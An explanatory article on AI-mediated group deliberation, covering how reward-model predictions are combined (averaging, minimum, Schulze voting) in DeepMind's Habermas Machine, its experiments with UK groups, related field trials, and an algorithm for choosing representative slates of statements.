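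The candidates may have been too similar. An egalitarian objective can't select a statement like C if the drafting model never writes one, and all 16 drafts came from the same model and the same opinions. Producing more than 16 might not help much. When Blair and Larson selected statements by how well they fitted the worst-fitted person, that person's misfit fell from 18.59 with one candidate to 6.92 with 20, then stopped improving, and was 7.43 with 50. But they measured misfit with a language model's probabilities instead of human ratings, and didn't compare the minimum with the mean on the same candidates.

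Group size probably matters too. In a group of five, if one person's score drops from 5 to 1, the mean falls by 0.8, which is often enough to make a candidate statement lose. In a group of 50, the same drop lowers the mean by only 0.08. Maximizing the mean therefore protects individuals fairly well in small groups, while the objectives can diverge more in large ones.

The undetermined constants could also explain the result. If predicted levels aren't comparable between people, the minimum may identify the wrong person as least satisfied, and the product may behave almost exactly like the mean, depending on how the scores were made positive. Even if the levels are comparable, the minimum relies on a single prediction, so it is more sensitive to errors than an average of five.

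The experiment can't separate these explanations. A first step would be to count how often the three objectives chose different statements from the same 16 candidates. If their choices rarely differed, the candidates were too similar or the scores too closely correlated. If their choices often differed and people still rated the statements about equally, the predictions are more likely to be the problem.

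### Later comparisons

Several later projects did find that the combining rule mattered, though in different settings. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a language model on feedback from groups that keep their data separate. It measures fairness with an index that equals 1 when every group gets the same reward. A rule that adjusts the groups' weights during training often scored 0.99 on this index and was generally fairer than the alternatives, while its average and minimum scores remained competitive.

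*APPA* (2026) takes a similar approach, giving more weight to groups that the model has served badly and returning to a plain average once the index reaches 0.99. That switch makes sense because the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are all the same when everyone's score is equal.

*Policy Aggregation* (2024) compares six rules in simulations where each person's rewards are already known. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules did worse than the other four on Nash welfare and on a measure of inequality. In *GTAlign* (2025), training with a product-type reward raised the paper's measure of social welfare by an average of 7.2% and beat training with a weighted sum. The two parties in that study are a user and the language model, so it provides little evidence about groups of people.

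The first two projects and *GTAlign* use the objective to train a model, so its effect can build up over many updates. An objective has much less room to affect the result when it only selects one of 16 finished drafts. These projects also measure success with model scores or simulated rewards. None of them asks members of a real group to rate statements chosen under different objectives, as the 2022 experiment did.

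The mean remains a common default. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), AI agents stand in for lawmakers, a language model writes several candidate statements in each round, and the system keeps the one with the highest average rating. Given how reward models learn, averaging is easier to defend than choosing by the minimum or the product, at least until someone trains a model whose score levels are comparable across people.

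## Combining predicted rankings: the Schulze method in the Habermas Machine

Averaging predicted scores requires comparing how strongly different people feel. Tessler and colleagues avoided that comparison in the Habermas Machine by using only the order of each participant's predicted scores.

### From scores to rankings

The reward model scores every candidate statement for every participant. The system then ranks the statements from highest to lowest score for each participant, treats each ranking as a predicted ballot, and counts the ballots as in an election.

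Adding a constant to one person's scores or widening the gaps between them doesn't change that person's ranking. Participants whose preferences are easy to predict therefore no longer get extra influence. Each person has one vote between any two candidate statements, and Tessler and colleagues attribute the procedure's fairness to this equal weight.

The drawback is that sorting discards the model's confidence. Suppose three participants' scores favour one candidate by 0.01 points and the other two participants' scores favour a second candidate by 3 points. The first candidate wins the vote 3 to 2. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 gives the higher-scored candidate about a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%, so the model's probabilities imply about 3.4 expected votes for the second candidate. Small gaps are probably common among 16 drafts written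 from the same opinions.

### Near-copies and split votes

A language model that drafts 16 statements from the same opinions will often write several near-duplicates, which some voting rules handle badly.

Suppose three of five participants favour a sugar tax and two oppose it. The model writes three versions of a statement for the tax (T1, T2 and T3) and one statement against it (N). Each supporter likes a different version best. If the system counted only first choices, N would win with two votes, while T1, T2 and T3 would get one each, even though three of the five participants prefer all three of those statements to N.

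Copies can also help a position. In a Borda count, a statement earns one point for every statement below it on each ballot. With one statement on each side, the statement for the tax (T) beats the statement against it (N1) by 3 points to 2. Suppose the model adds a second statement against the tax (N2), which everyone likes slightly less than N1. The three supporters rank them T, N1, N2, and the two opponents rank them N1, N2, T. T now gets 6 points and N1 gets 7, so adding N2 makes the minority's position win.

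Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding clones of an option neither helps nor hurts that option's side. Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because it has this property.

Averaging doesn't have a clone problem, because a candidate's mean score doesn't depend on the other statements the model wrote. The clone problem therefore explains why the team preferred this ranked rule to others, but not why it gave up averaging.

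### How the Schulze method picks a winner

Markus Schulze proposed the method in 1997. In *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018, updated as recently as October 2026), he counts more than 200 organizations that use it, including the Debian software project and the Wikimedia Foundation. In *A new monotonic, clone-independent, reversal symmetric, and Condorcet-consistent single-winner election method* (2019), he starts from the idea that a good rule should overrule as few voters as possible. To that end, an older rule, MinMax, picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is the smallest, but clones can distort its results. Schulze presents his method as a slight modification of MinMax that fixes this, and reports that the two agree in almost 99% of randomly simulated elections.

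The method has four steps:

1. **Count every pair.** For each pair of candidates *a* and *b*, count the participants who rank *a* above *b*, written *N*[*a*, *b*], and those who rank *b* above *a*. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs.
2. **Measure the paths.** A path from *a* to *b* is a chain of candidates that starts at *a* and ends at *b*, such as *a* → *c* → *b*. The strength of each link is the number of participants who rank the earlier candidate above the later one, and a path is only as strong as its weakest link.
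3. **Find the strongest path in each direction.** In symbols, its strength is

$$P[a,b] = \max_{\text{paths from } a \text{ to } b} \ \min_{\text{links } c \to d \text{ on the path}} N[c,d]$$

4. **Compare the two directions.** Candidate *a* beats *b* if *P*[*a*, *b*] is greater than *P*[*b*, *a*]. The winner is the candidate that no other candidate beats. If there are several, they tie.

Schulze proves that these victories never form a circle, so at least one candidate always remains.

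The paths matter only when the majorities themselves form a circle. Suppose seven participants rank three statements as follows: three rank them X, Y, Z; two rank them Y, Z, X; and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 5 votes to 2, Y beats Z by 5 to 2, and Z beats X by 4 to 3. Every statement loses to another, so the method compares paths:

| Pair | Strongest path in one direction | Strongest path in the other | Result |
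|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X → Y: 5 | Y → Z → X: 4 | X beats Y |
| X and Z | X → Y → Z: 5 | Z → X: 4 | X beats Z |
| Y and Z | Y → Z: 5 | Z → X → Y: 4 | Y beats Z |

X wins, although four of the seven participants prefer Z to X. Choosing Y or Z would go against a majority of five, so the method overrules the smallest of the three majorities.

If the model hadn't written Y, Z would have won by 4 votes to 3. A draft with no chance of winning can therefore change which of the others wins. Any ranked method that meets Arrow's other conditions has cases like this.

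Schulze's definition also allows incomplete ballots, by treating the options a voter leaves out as tied for last place. *Habermolt* uses a different rule because its AI representatives can add statements at any time, and Schulze's rule would put each new statement last on every earlier ballot. It instead puts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the representatives reconsider. A new statement in the middle still loses the pairwise vote to any statement that most representatives rank in their top half.

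### Ties in groups of five

Groups using the Habermas Machine usually have five members. With five voters and three statements, a cycle never produces a single winner.

Suppose the majorities favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A participant's ranking can agree with at most two of these majorities, because nobody can rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. The three majorities therefore contain at most 10 votes in total, and each needs at least 3. That leaves only two possibilities:

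- **3, 3 and 3.** Every strongest path has a strength of 3, so all three statements tie.
- **4, 3 and 3.** Suppose the majority of 4 is for X over Y. X beats Y, because the path back from Y to X has a strength of only 3. But Z ties with both of them, so X and Z share first place.

If five people ranked three statements at random, 540 of the 7,776 possible combinations, or about 7%, would contain a cycle. Two thirds of those would be three-way ties. Real rankings should produce fewer cycles because people who agree on an issue tend to like the same statements, but 16 candidates allow many more cycles than three do.

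With four statements, a cycle can have a single winner. Suppose two people rank the statements W, X, Y, Z, and the other three rank them X, Y, Z, W; Y, Z, W, X; and Z, W, X, Y. W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats Z, each by 4 to 1, while Z beats W by only 3 to 2. W has a path of strength 4 to every other statement, and no path back to W is stronger than 3, so W wins.

*Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect*, by Arora, Eppstein and Huynh, explains that the Schulze method always has a unique winner when all the margins of victory are different, but may otherwise need a separate tie-breaking procedure. When five people rank every statement, the only possible margins are 1, 3 and 5. Four statements make six pairs, so some margins must be equal.

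In their main article, Tessler and colleagues describe the election but not how the system breaks ties. They leave further details of the system to a supplement. Schulze's own procedure breaks ties with a ranking of the candidates, which can come from ballots drawn at random. A developer could also break ties with the predicted scores, but this would again compare strength of preference between people, which the rankings were meant to avoid.

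### A simulated election and a real one

Chooi and colleagues describe how the Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method at two stages. First, the drafting model writes 16 candidate statements, and the method picks one using the predicted rankings. The system does this four times to produce four statements for participants to see. The participants then rank these statements themselves, and the same method picks the winner from their real rankings.

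The simulated election can rank more drafts than people could. Four runs of 16 drafts each produce 64, so for a group of five the reward model makes 320 predictions, one per member for each draft. This stage can remove drafts that misread the group or take a position few members hold, if the predictions are good enough to identify them.

The real election can correct prediction errors. If the reward model failed to predict that most participants would dislike some proposal, they can rank the statements containing it below the others. This works only if at least one of the four statements leaves that proposal out. The same reward model chose all four using the same opinions, so a systematic error could easily affect them all. The participants also can't bring back a better draft that the simulated election rejected. If all four statements are poor, they can only criticize the winner and let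 the system revise it.

A second vote under the same rule doesn't change how the system treats a minority either. Participants rate how strongly they endorse each of the four statements, but these ratings don't affect which one wins.

Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the results. They make clear in their 2026 paper that they were measuring the reward model and the voting rule together. The finding supports selecting statements by predicted preference, but it doesn't show whether the Schulze method selects better statements than averaging the same predictions would.

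### Strength of objection counts for nothing

The new rule uses only the order of each person's predicted scores and ignores their size. In the earlier example of candidates A, B and C, the first four people rank them A, B, C, and the fifth, whose predicted scores were 1, 3 and 4, ranks them C, B, A. A beats both B and C by 4 votes to 1, so it is the group statement.

The result would be the same whether the fifth person's score for A were 2.9 or minus 100. As long as A stays at the bottom of that person's ranking, the objection counts as one vote against A in each comparison.

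A also had the highest mean, so the two rules agree here. They can disagree when the majority has only a slight preference. Suppose another candidate, D, scores 6.1, 6.1, 5.1, 5.1 and 1, against B's 6, 6, 5, 5 and 3. Four people like D slightly more than B, while the fifth likes it much less. B has the higher mean, 5.0 to 4.68, but D wins the vote by 4 to 1. The Schulze method therefore removes most of the protection that a strong objector in a small group gets from averaging, though it also prevents "fanaticism".

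How much protection this removed in practice is unclear, because the reward model's scores were never a reliable measure of how strongly people feel. Blair and Larson report some indirect evidence from their own version of the Habermas Machine. The worst-fitted participant's average perplexity was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50, and it was higher at every number they tried in between. Selecting directly for that participant's fit had reduced the misfit, as described earlier. That method had an advantage because it selected on nearly the same quantity that the test measured, but the comparison is consistent with a rule that gives no special weight to the least satisfied person.

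### What the method guarantees

An option that wins every pairwise vote is called a Condorcet winner. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) confirms that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only Schulze winner. In a group of five, any statement that three people rank first therefore wins, however the other two rank it.

Schulze also proves that if everyone prefers one statement to another, the second can't win. He proves that the method is monotone too, meaning that the winning statement still wins if someone moves it up their ranking and changes nothing else. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) notes that very few methods are both monotone and independent of clones, and names Ranked Pairs as the only other well-established method with similar properties.

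The method also has some odd failures. *Split Cycle* (2020), which proposes a rival method, shows that adding a losing option can make the previous winner lose, even though a majority prefers that winner to the added option. It also points to an example in Schulze's own work where the method fails a condition called positive involvement, which means that an option that would have won loses because extra voters who rank it first take part.

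Independence of clones is also limited to statements that every participant ranks next to each other. Suppose T1 is for the sugar tax and N is against it, and T1 wins by 3 votes to 2. The model then adds T2, a slightly different statement for the tax. Two supporters rank the statements T2, T1, N, and both opponents rank them N, T2, T1. The third supporter dislikes something in the new wording and ranks them T1, N, T2. T2 now beats T1 by 4 to 1, T1 beats N by 3 to 2, and N beats T2 by 3 to 2. This is the cycle of 4, 3 and 3, so T2 and N tie for first place. Because one supporter disliked the new wording, N could win even though only two of the five participants oppose the tax.

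Chooi and colleagues call clone independence "brittle" for this reason. With 16 drafts of varying similarity, exact clones are probably rare, so the theorem offers less protection than the Habermas Machine's designers may have wanted. Participants may also find the protection hard to see. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that the Schulze method doesn't meet a stricter standard, under which it must be obvious that adding clones has no effect. Ranked Pairs meets this standard, and so does the single transferable vote, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices in each round.

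Chooi and colleagues also question whether ignoring copies is desirable. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If participants regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, clone independence ensures that the insulting statement wins. They would rather treat its rarity among the drafts as a sign that it is a fringe position, and let the minority block it. The minority would then depend on the drafting model to produce a fair mix of positions, rather than on the majority not to choose the insult.

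## Revision through critiques, and what happened in real groups

In the Habermas Machine experiments, Tessler and colleagues ran sessions of about an hour, in which a group of usually five people worked through three questions without ever communicating directly. Each question took about 15 minutes and had six steps:

1. Each participant spent five minutes writing a private opinion. The average length was 65 words, typically a position and a reason for it.
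2. The system produced four initial statements. Participants rated how strongly they endorsed each one and how good its argument was, then ranked them. The Schulze method picked the winner.
3. Each participant wrote a short private critique of the winning statement.
4. The drafting model used the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write new candidates. The reward model now predicted each participant's rankings from their opinion and critique together.
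5. Participants rated and ranked the revised statements, and the Schulze method picked a winner again.
6. Each participant chose between the initial winner and the revised winner.

People write their opinions before they see a draft, so they may not mention something that the draft later gets wrong. A critique can supply that information. The cycle could be repeated any number of times, but the experiments included only one revision.

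Participants also rated how much they agreed with a sentence about each issue, such as "Taxes are too high", before the first question and after the last one. Unlike the ratings of the group statements, these ratings show whether people changed their minds.

The team ran seven experiments in 2023 with adults in the United Kingdom, and registered the sample sizes and main analyses in advance. The often-quoted total of 5,734 participants includes people who supplied training data, and each experiment was much smaller. The abstract gives this total when reporting that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, but only 439 people took part in that comparison.

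### Against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus for each statement the group preferred, up to about half their base pay. In each of four rounds, the other members compared the mediator's statement with one from the Habermas Machine, without a critique phase.

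Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. After adjusting for repeated judgments by the same people and groups, the team estimated the probability of this preference at 57.5% (95% interval 53.5% to 61.4%). The machine's statements had 36% greater odds of a higher endorsement rating and 54% greater odds of a higher quality rating. They were also longer, but their advantage in endorsement remained when the team controlled for length.

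That is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators, and the machine could also choose from 16 drafts using predictions of what each member would like. A professional who could question the participants and revise the text might well have done better. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale than on the size of the lead, since the machine needed seconds and the mediators needed several minutes.

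Another 155 people, who weren't in the groups, judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarizing. The article's one-page summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on using AI to expand public deliberation, repeats the claim.

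People may also have trusted the statements more because a machine wrote them. In the standard sessions, participants knew that an algorithm had produced the text. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who argue that participants may have seen the system as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same statement but telling some that a person wrote it and others that a machine did.

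### Whether the critiques helped

Tessler and colleagues tested the full procedure, including the critique round, on three cohorts totaling 1,692 people in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 rounds. In their final choice, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time in the three cohorts. The preference also held on topics the team had kept out of the training data.

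By that point, though, participants had spent several more minutes on the question and written a critique, and they might have preferred the revision simply because of that effort. To check this, the team recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as usual, but some of the statements they then ranked came from a version of the machine that hadn't received the critiques. Participants had therefore put in the same effort whichever version wrote the statement.

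They still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, and the difference remained significant after the team controlled for length (*p* < 0.004), so the content of the critiques helped. It's harder to tell how much of the original 64% to 68% preference was due to that content, because the main article gives the control result as a regression coefficient (0.34) rather than a percentage.

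The control also doesn't show whether the gain came from better drafts, better predictions or both, because the drafting model and the reward model both received the critiques. The models may simply have benefited from having more text from each person, so a second paragraph of opinion, written without seeing the statement, might have helped about as much. However, the revised statements gave more weight to minority opinions than the initial ones did, which suggests that people used the critiques to object to what the first statement had left out.

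### Whether people changed their minds

Tessler and colleagues measured division within a group as the difference between the percentages of members on each side of an issue. A unanimous group scores 100, a group split four to one scores 60, and one split three to two scores 20. They call this measure "group agreement", although it reflects members' own positions on the issue, not their views of the group statement.

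After the sessions, group agreement had risen by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts, or about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching sides can move the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such switch in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two cohorts had similar increases.

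The machine's statements contain other people's views, so participants might have changed their minds just from learning what others thought. To test this, the team ran a version in which 372 people in 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Group agreement didn't rise (−0.5 points, *p* = 0.64), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

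The participants in this test didn't talk to one another, however, so the result doesn't show that the Habermas Machine reduces division more than an ordinary conversation would. The reading groups also skipped the critique phase, so they spent less time engaging with each issue than the mediated groups did.

The experiment with human mediators had no critique phase either. In rounds where the human's statement won, Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in participants' positions. The analysis was exploratory and covered only selected rounds, but it suggests that people can converge without writing critiques after reading a good group statement, whether a machine or a person wrote it.

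Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the other members' initial positions. The team takes this as a sign that a good statement allows people to shift their views. The causation could also be reversed, since people who are already moving towards the group's view have more reason to endorse its statement.

Groups moved towards the majority view more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the initial minority in 20% to 26%. The later paper by Tessler and colleagues reports that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. This is somewhat reassuring, though people don't always notice such pressure.

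The surveys at the end of each round show that participants could endorse a text without changing their minds. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30.1% of cases, moving in some other direction in 4.6%, and not changing their view in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. In at least 27% of cases, participants must therefore have preferred the group's text without reporting a change of view. For these people, the machine may have expressed their existing view better than they had in five minutes.

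### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants in the other experiments came from a crowdsourcing platform. Tessler and colleagues wanted a sample closer to the British public, so they worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. These participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023.

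Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before deliberating, but this one skipped that phase and used the same procedure as the main experiments. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the team could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced groups had, and group agreement rose again. On five of the nine questions, the team found some evidence of a common shift:

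| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two questions and more marginal for the other three. Opinions on Brexit didn't shift. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings wasn't statistically significant.

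These findings were exploratory. Everyone in the assembly used the machine, so there was no comparison group to show how far people would have moved after just thinking and writing about prisons or asylum for a few minutes. Participants also gave their second ratings right after the discussions, so the changes may not have lasted.

The machine might have pushed people in one direction. The team checked whether groups moved further towards agreeing with a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship (*p* = 0.15). But the estimate was slightly positive and the check covered only about 126 discussions, so the result makes a large effect less likely without ruling out a small one. A statement could also influence people through its arguments, even if its overall position is in the middle.

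### From a statement to a decision

None of these experiments required a group to act on its statement. The participant who wanted lower speed limits might endorse a text about better enforcement near schools without changing their mind or agreeing with the group on what to do. They might still want lower limits and vote against a council plan that leaves them unchanged.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they consider it the result of a fair process, even if it doesn't fully match their view. Their 2026 paper defines common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement describing where the group agrees and where it still disagrees would fit this definition. They describe the machine's output as a proposal for people to criticize, amend, approve or reject, and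 say it isn't meant to set binding policy on its own.

Carrying out a decision may also depend on how the participants feel about each other. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects that the 2024 experiments measured endorsement and agreement but not trust, empathy or mutual respect. Sætra thinks that much of the work of democracy happens through friction between people in a discussion, and that the machine removes this friction. Participants in Tessler and colleagues' experiments often reported learning about other viewpoints, which partly answers the objection. But people can learn what someone thinks without trusting them, and the 2026 paper concedes that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust one another.

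Other experiments have tested chatbots that join live discussions to help groups that do make decisions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss, in groups of three, how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. Members set their own allocations before and after a five-minute chat, so the researchers could measure whether the allocations became more alike.

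In the study that included groups without a facilitator, the chatbot didn't significantly increase consensus. Participants still preferred having it, most often because they found it inclusive, although neither the transcripts nor the surveys showed more equal participation. The chatbots also shifted the share of the groups' money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points.

The lack of an effect may be partly because every group already had an incentive to agree, since groups with more consensus had more say over the final donations. The chatbots also had only five minutes. They didn't predict individual endorsement or choose among drafts of a group statement, so the study doesn't test the Habermas Machine. It is still a reason not to treat approval of a process as evidence of agreement.

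*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a different result for groups whose members had to share information and vote on a decision. The odds of a unanimous vote were 4.75 times as high with a chatbot facilitating the whole group as without one (95% interval 1.82 to 12.36), and 4.11 times as high with facilitation at the individual level. Groups with either kind of facilitation also sent nearly 60% more messages about reaching consensus. The intervals are wide, but the results are still good evidence of an effect. Whether AI facilitation leads to agreement on an action seems to depend on the task and on what the AI does.

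### What the designers leave open

Tessler and colleagues tested only people in the UK, on questions relevant to the UK, in groups of up to five, though they see no reason why the results should be peculiar to Britain. The machine can't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed group statement. The researchers reduced this risk by screening the questions, which a government consulting the public on a bitter dispute couldn't always do. They recommend using the machine only as part of a larger process, with participants carefully selected to represent the people affected.

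Their 2026 paper is optimistic about what AI mediation could do but cautious about the evidence so far, because there is still relatively little empirical work. It asks whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, and whether they would trust the system enough for it to survive a political fight. It also raises a fairness problem. If the reward model is less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, their simulated votes will represent them less well, even though every vote counts equally. People over 65 were underrepresented in the data used to train the system.

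It is also unclear how well the method would work for large groups. Current language models can read thousands of opinions, but people would struggle to check whether a single statement reflected them fairly. Tessler and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements in clusters of ten tables, and then combine the ten results. Participants could inspect the text at every level, but errors or omissions at one level could carry through to the next.

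People may also be reluctant to join. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were reacting to the idea and hadn't tried a system. Still, if sceptics stay away, a group can strongly endorse its statement without representing the public.

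### Few replications and some related trials

By late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the Habermas Machine experiments with new human groups. The original team's results are fairly consistent across three main cohorts and the citizens' assembly, but the same organization built the system, ran the sessions and analysed the data.

DeepMind published the questions and participants' responses, and other researchers have reused them. For example, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the machine's group statements to study ambiguous wording. Researchers can learn about the original statements this way, but not whether a new set of people would respond the same way.

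Simulated participants aren't a good substitute for real ones. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used AI agents to recreate 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, starting each agent with one participant's answer from before the discussion. In one comparison, the share of groups reaching full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points higher for the agents than for the people, depending on the type of model. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did, but a large gap in consensus remained when Shao matched the groups for participation. A replication of the Habermas Machine with simulated people could therefore find far too much agreement.

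The field trials so far have tested related tools. In spring 2026, 470 students at the University of Turku in Finland discussed the use of AI in their studies. They talked online for about two hours in 86 small groups, each with a trained human facilitator (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*). A language model helped develop the recommendations, and the groups sent 258 of them to the university, which was updating its AI guidelines. This gave the discussions a practical purpose that the DeepMind sessions lacked.

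The students' feedback was very positive, but the effect of the language model isn't known yet. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues) appears to describe the same event, as a randomized experiment that varied whether groups used AI to learn about the topic and whether they used it to bring different viewpoints together. Its results should help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a well-run discussion. *Supporting Citizens’ Assemblies with AI Tools* describes the researchers' earlier pilot at a Finnish citizens' assembly on energy consumption in the winter of 2025, where they tried generative AI for tasks such as writing questions for experts and editing the arguments in the assembly's statement.

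The Washington, D.C., government launched a platform called Deliberation.io in July 2025 with researchers from MIT and Stanford. According to StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*, people answer a question about the city's role in supporting AI innovation, read and vote on each other's comments, and answer follow-up questions. The software aims to highlight a range of perspectives rather than write one statement for everyone to endorse. It was still in testing four months after the launch. In *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, a team member told The Stanford Daily that they hoped to work on real policy issues so that the discussions would feel higher-stakes.

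## Choosing several statements to represent a population

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a small group can endorse. In a larger population, the only statement that nearly everyone accepts may say very little. Fish and colleagues instead look for a slate of statements in which a view held by about a fifth of the people gets about a fifth of the places.

This is similar to electing a committee, where a party with 40% of the voters should win about 40% of the seats. But here the candidates are all the texts anyone could write, so no algorithm can go through them one by one. Fish and colleagues' algorithm reaches them only through two kinds of query:

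- A discriminative query, DISC(*i*, α), returns *uᵢ*(α), which is person *i*'s utility for statement α, or how well the statement captures that person's view. A personalized reward model does much the same job.
- A generative query, GEN(*S*, *r*), takes a set of people *S* and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest utility among those people is as high as possible.

In symbols, with max₍ᵣ₎ standing for the *r*-th largest value, the generative query is

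$$\text{GEN}(S,r)=\underset{\alpha}{\arg\max}\ \max\nolimits_{(r)}\{u_i(\alpha) : i\in S\}$$

With 100 people and *r* = 20, the query looks for the statement that a group of 20 likes as much as possible, whatever the other 80 think of it. At *r* = 100, it maximizes the approval of the least satisfied person, like the egalitarian objective. At *r* = 1, the statement only has to please one person.

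Fish and colleagues' proofs assume that both queries return perfect answers. The proofs don't depend on a particular model, so they will still apply to better models.

### What counts as representative

Their standard is balanced justified representation (BJR). Take *n* people and a slate *W* of *k* statements. The slate satisfies BJR if there is a way to match each person *i* to one statement ω(*i*) on it, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), such that no group *S*, statement α and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

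1. |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*
2. *uᵢ*(α) ≥ θ for every *i* in *S*
3. *uᵢ*(ω(*i*)) < θ for every *i* in *S*

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and all its members rate the same possible statement at θ or higher, then at least one of them must be matched to a statement they rate at θ or higher.

The rule requires only one satisfied member per group, but it applies to every group of sufficient size. So among people who would all rate some statement at θ or higher, fewer than *n*/*k* can have a match they rate below θ. With 100 people and five statements, if 40 people would all give some unwritten statement top marks, at most 19 of them can have a match they rate lower. The limit is also 19 for a group of exactly 20, so the rule guarantees only one of them a match they give top marks.

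The matching has to be balanced, or a slate could misrepresent how common each view is. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side would give everyone a statement they like, but it would make the group look evenly split.

A simpler rule might require that no group of *n*/*k* people has a statement they all prefer to their own matches. Fish and colleagues show that this rule can be impossible to satisfy. In their example, six people form two trios that care about different statements, and the slate has three statements, so one trio gets at most one statement it cares about. In each trio, the first person likes α best and γ second, the second likes β best and α second, and the third likes γ best and β second. If the trio gets α, the second and third people both prefer β, which breaks the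 rule because *n*/*k* is two. The other two choices fail in the same way. The common threshold θ avoids this problem.

The threshold also means that BJR compares ratings between people. The algorithm gives the same result if everyone's scale changes in the same way, but it relies on one person's "mostly" meaning about the same as another's. The Bradley-Terry scores in DeepMind's 2022 system couldn't be compared between people in this way. Fish and colleagues ask people for ratings with labelled levels and don't train on pairwise comparisons, so it is easier to accept their assumption that ratings are comparable.

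### The greedy algorithm

The algorithm builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. Run a generative query on everyone still in *S*, with *r* = *n*/*k* rounded up, and add the resulting statement to the slate.
2. Use discriminative queries to find the *n*/*k* people in *S* who like the statement most. Match them to it and remove them from *S*.
3. Repeat until the slate has *k* statements.

To prove that this satisfies BJR, suppose at least *n*/*k* people all rate some statement α′ at θ or higher. Everyone leaves *S* eventually, so consider the round in which the first member of this group leaves. The whole group was still in *S* when that round began, so at least *n*/*k* of the remaining people rated α′ at θ or higher. The generative query returns the statement that maximizes the rating met by at least *n*/*k* of the remaining people, so at least *n*/*k* of them must also rate the new statement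 at θ or higher. The algorithm removes the people who like the new statement most, so everyone it removes in that round, including the first member of the group, rates it at θ or higher. Since that member is matched to a statement they rate at least θ, the group doesn't violate BJR.

A small case shows how much the guarantee depends on group size. Suppose ten people discuss a sugar tax, six for it and four against, and the slate has room for two statements. They would rate three possible statements as follows, on a scale from 0 to 6:

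| Statement | Each of the six supporters | Each of the four opponents |
|---|---|---|
| For the tax | 6 | 0 |
| Against the tax | 0 | 6 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 |

Here *n*/*k* is 5. In the first round, the fifth-highest rating is 6 for the statement in favour, 3 for the compromise and 0 for the statement against, which only four people like. The algorithm picks the statement in favour and matches five supporters to it. The sixth supporter stays in *S* with the four opponents. The second statement has to suit all five of them, so the algorithm compares each statement's lowest rating within this group and picks the compromise, whose lowest rating is 3. The slate therefore has a statement for the tax and a compromise, but no statement against the tax.

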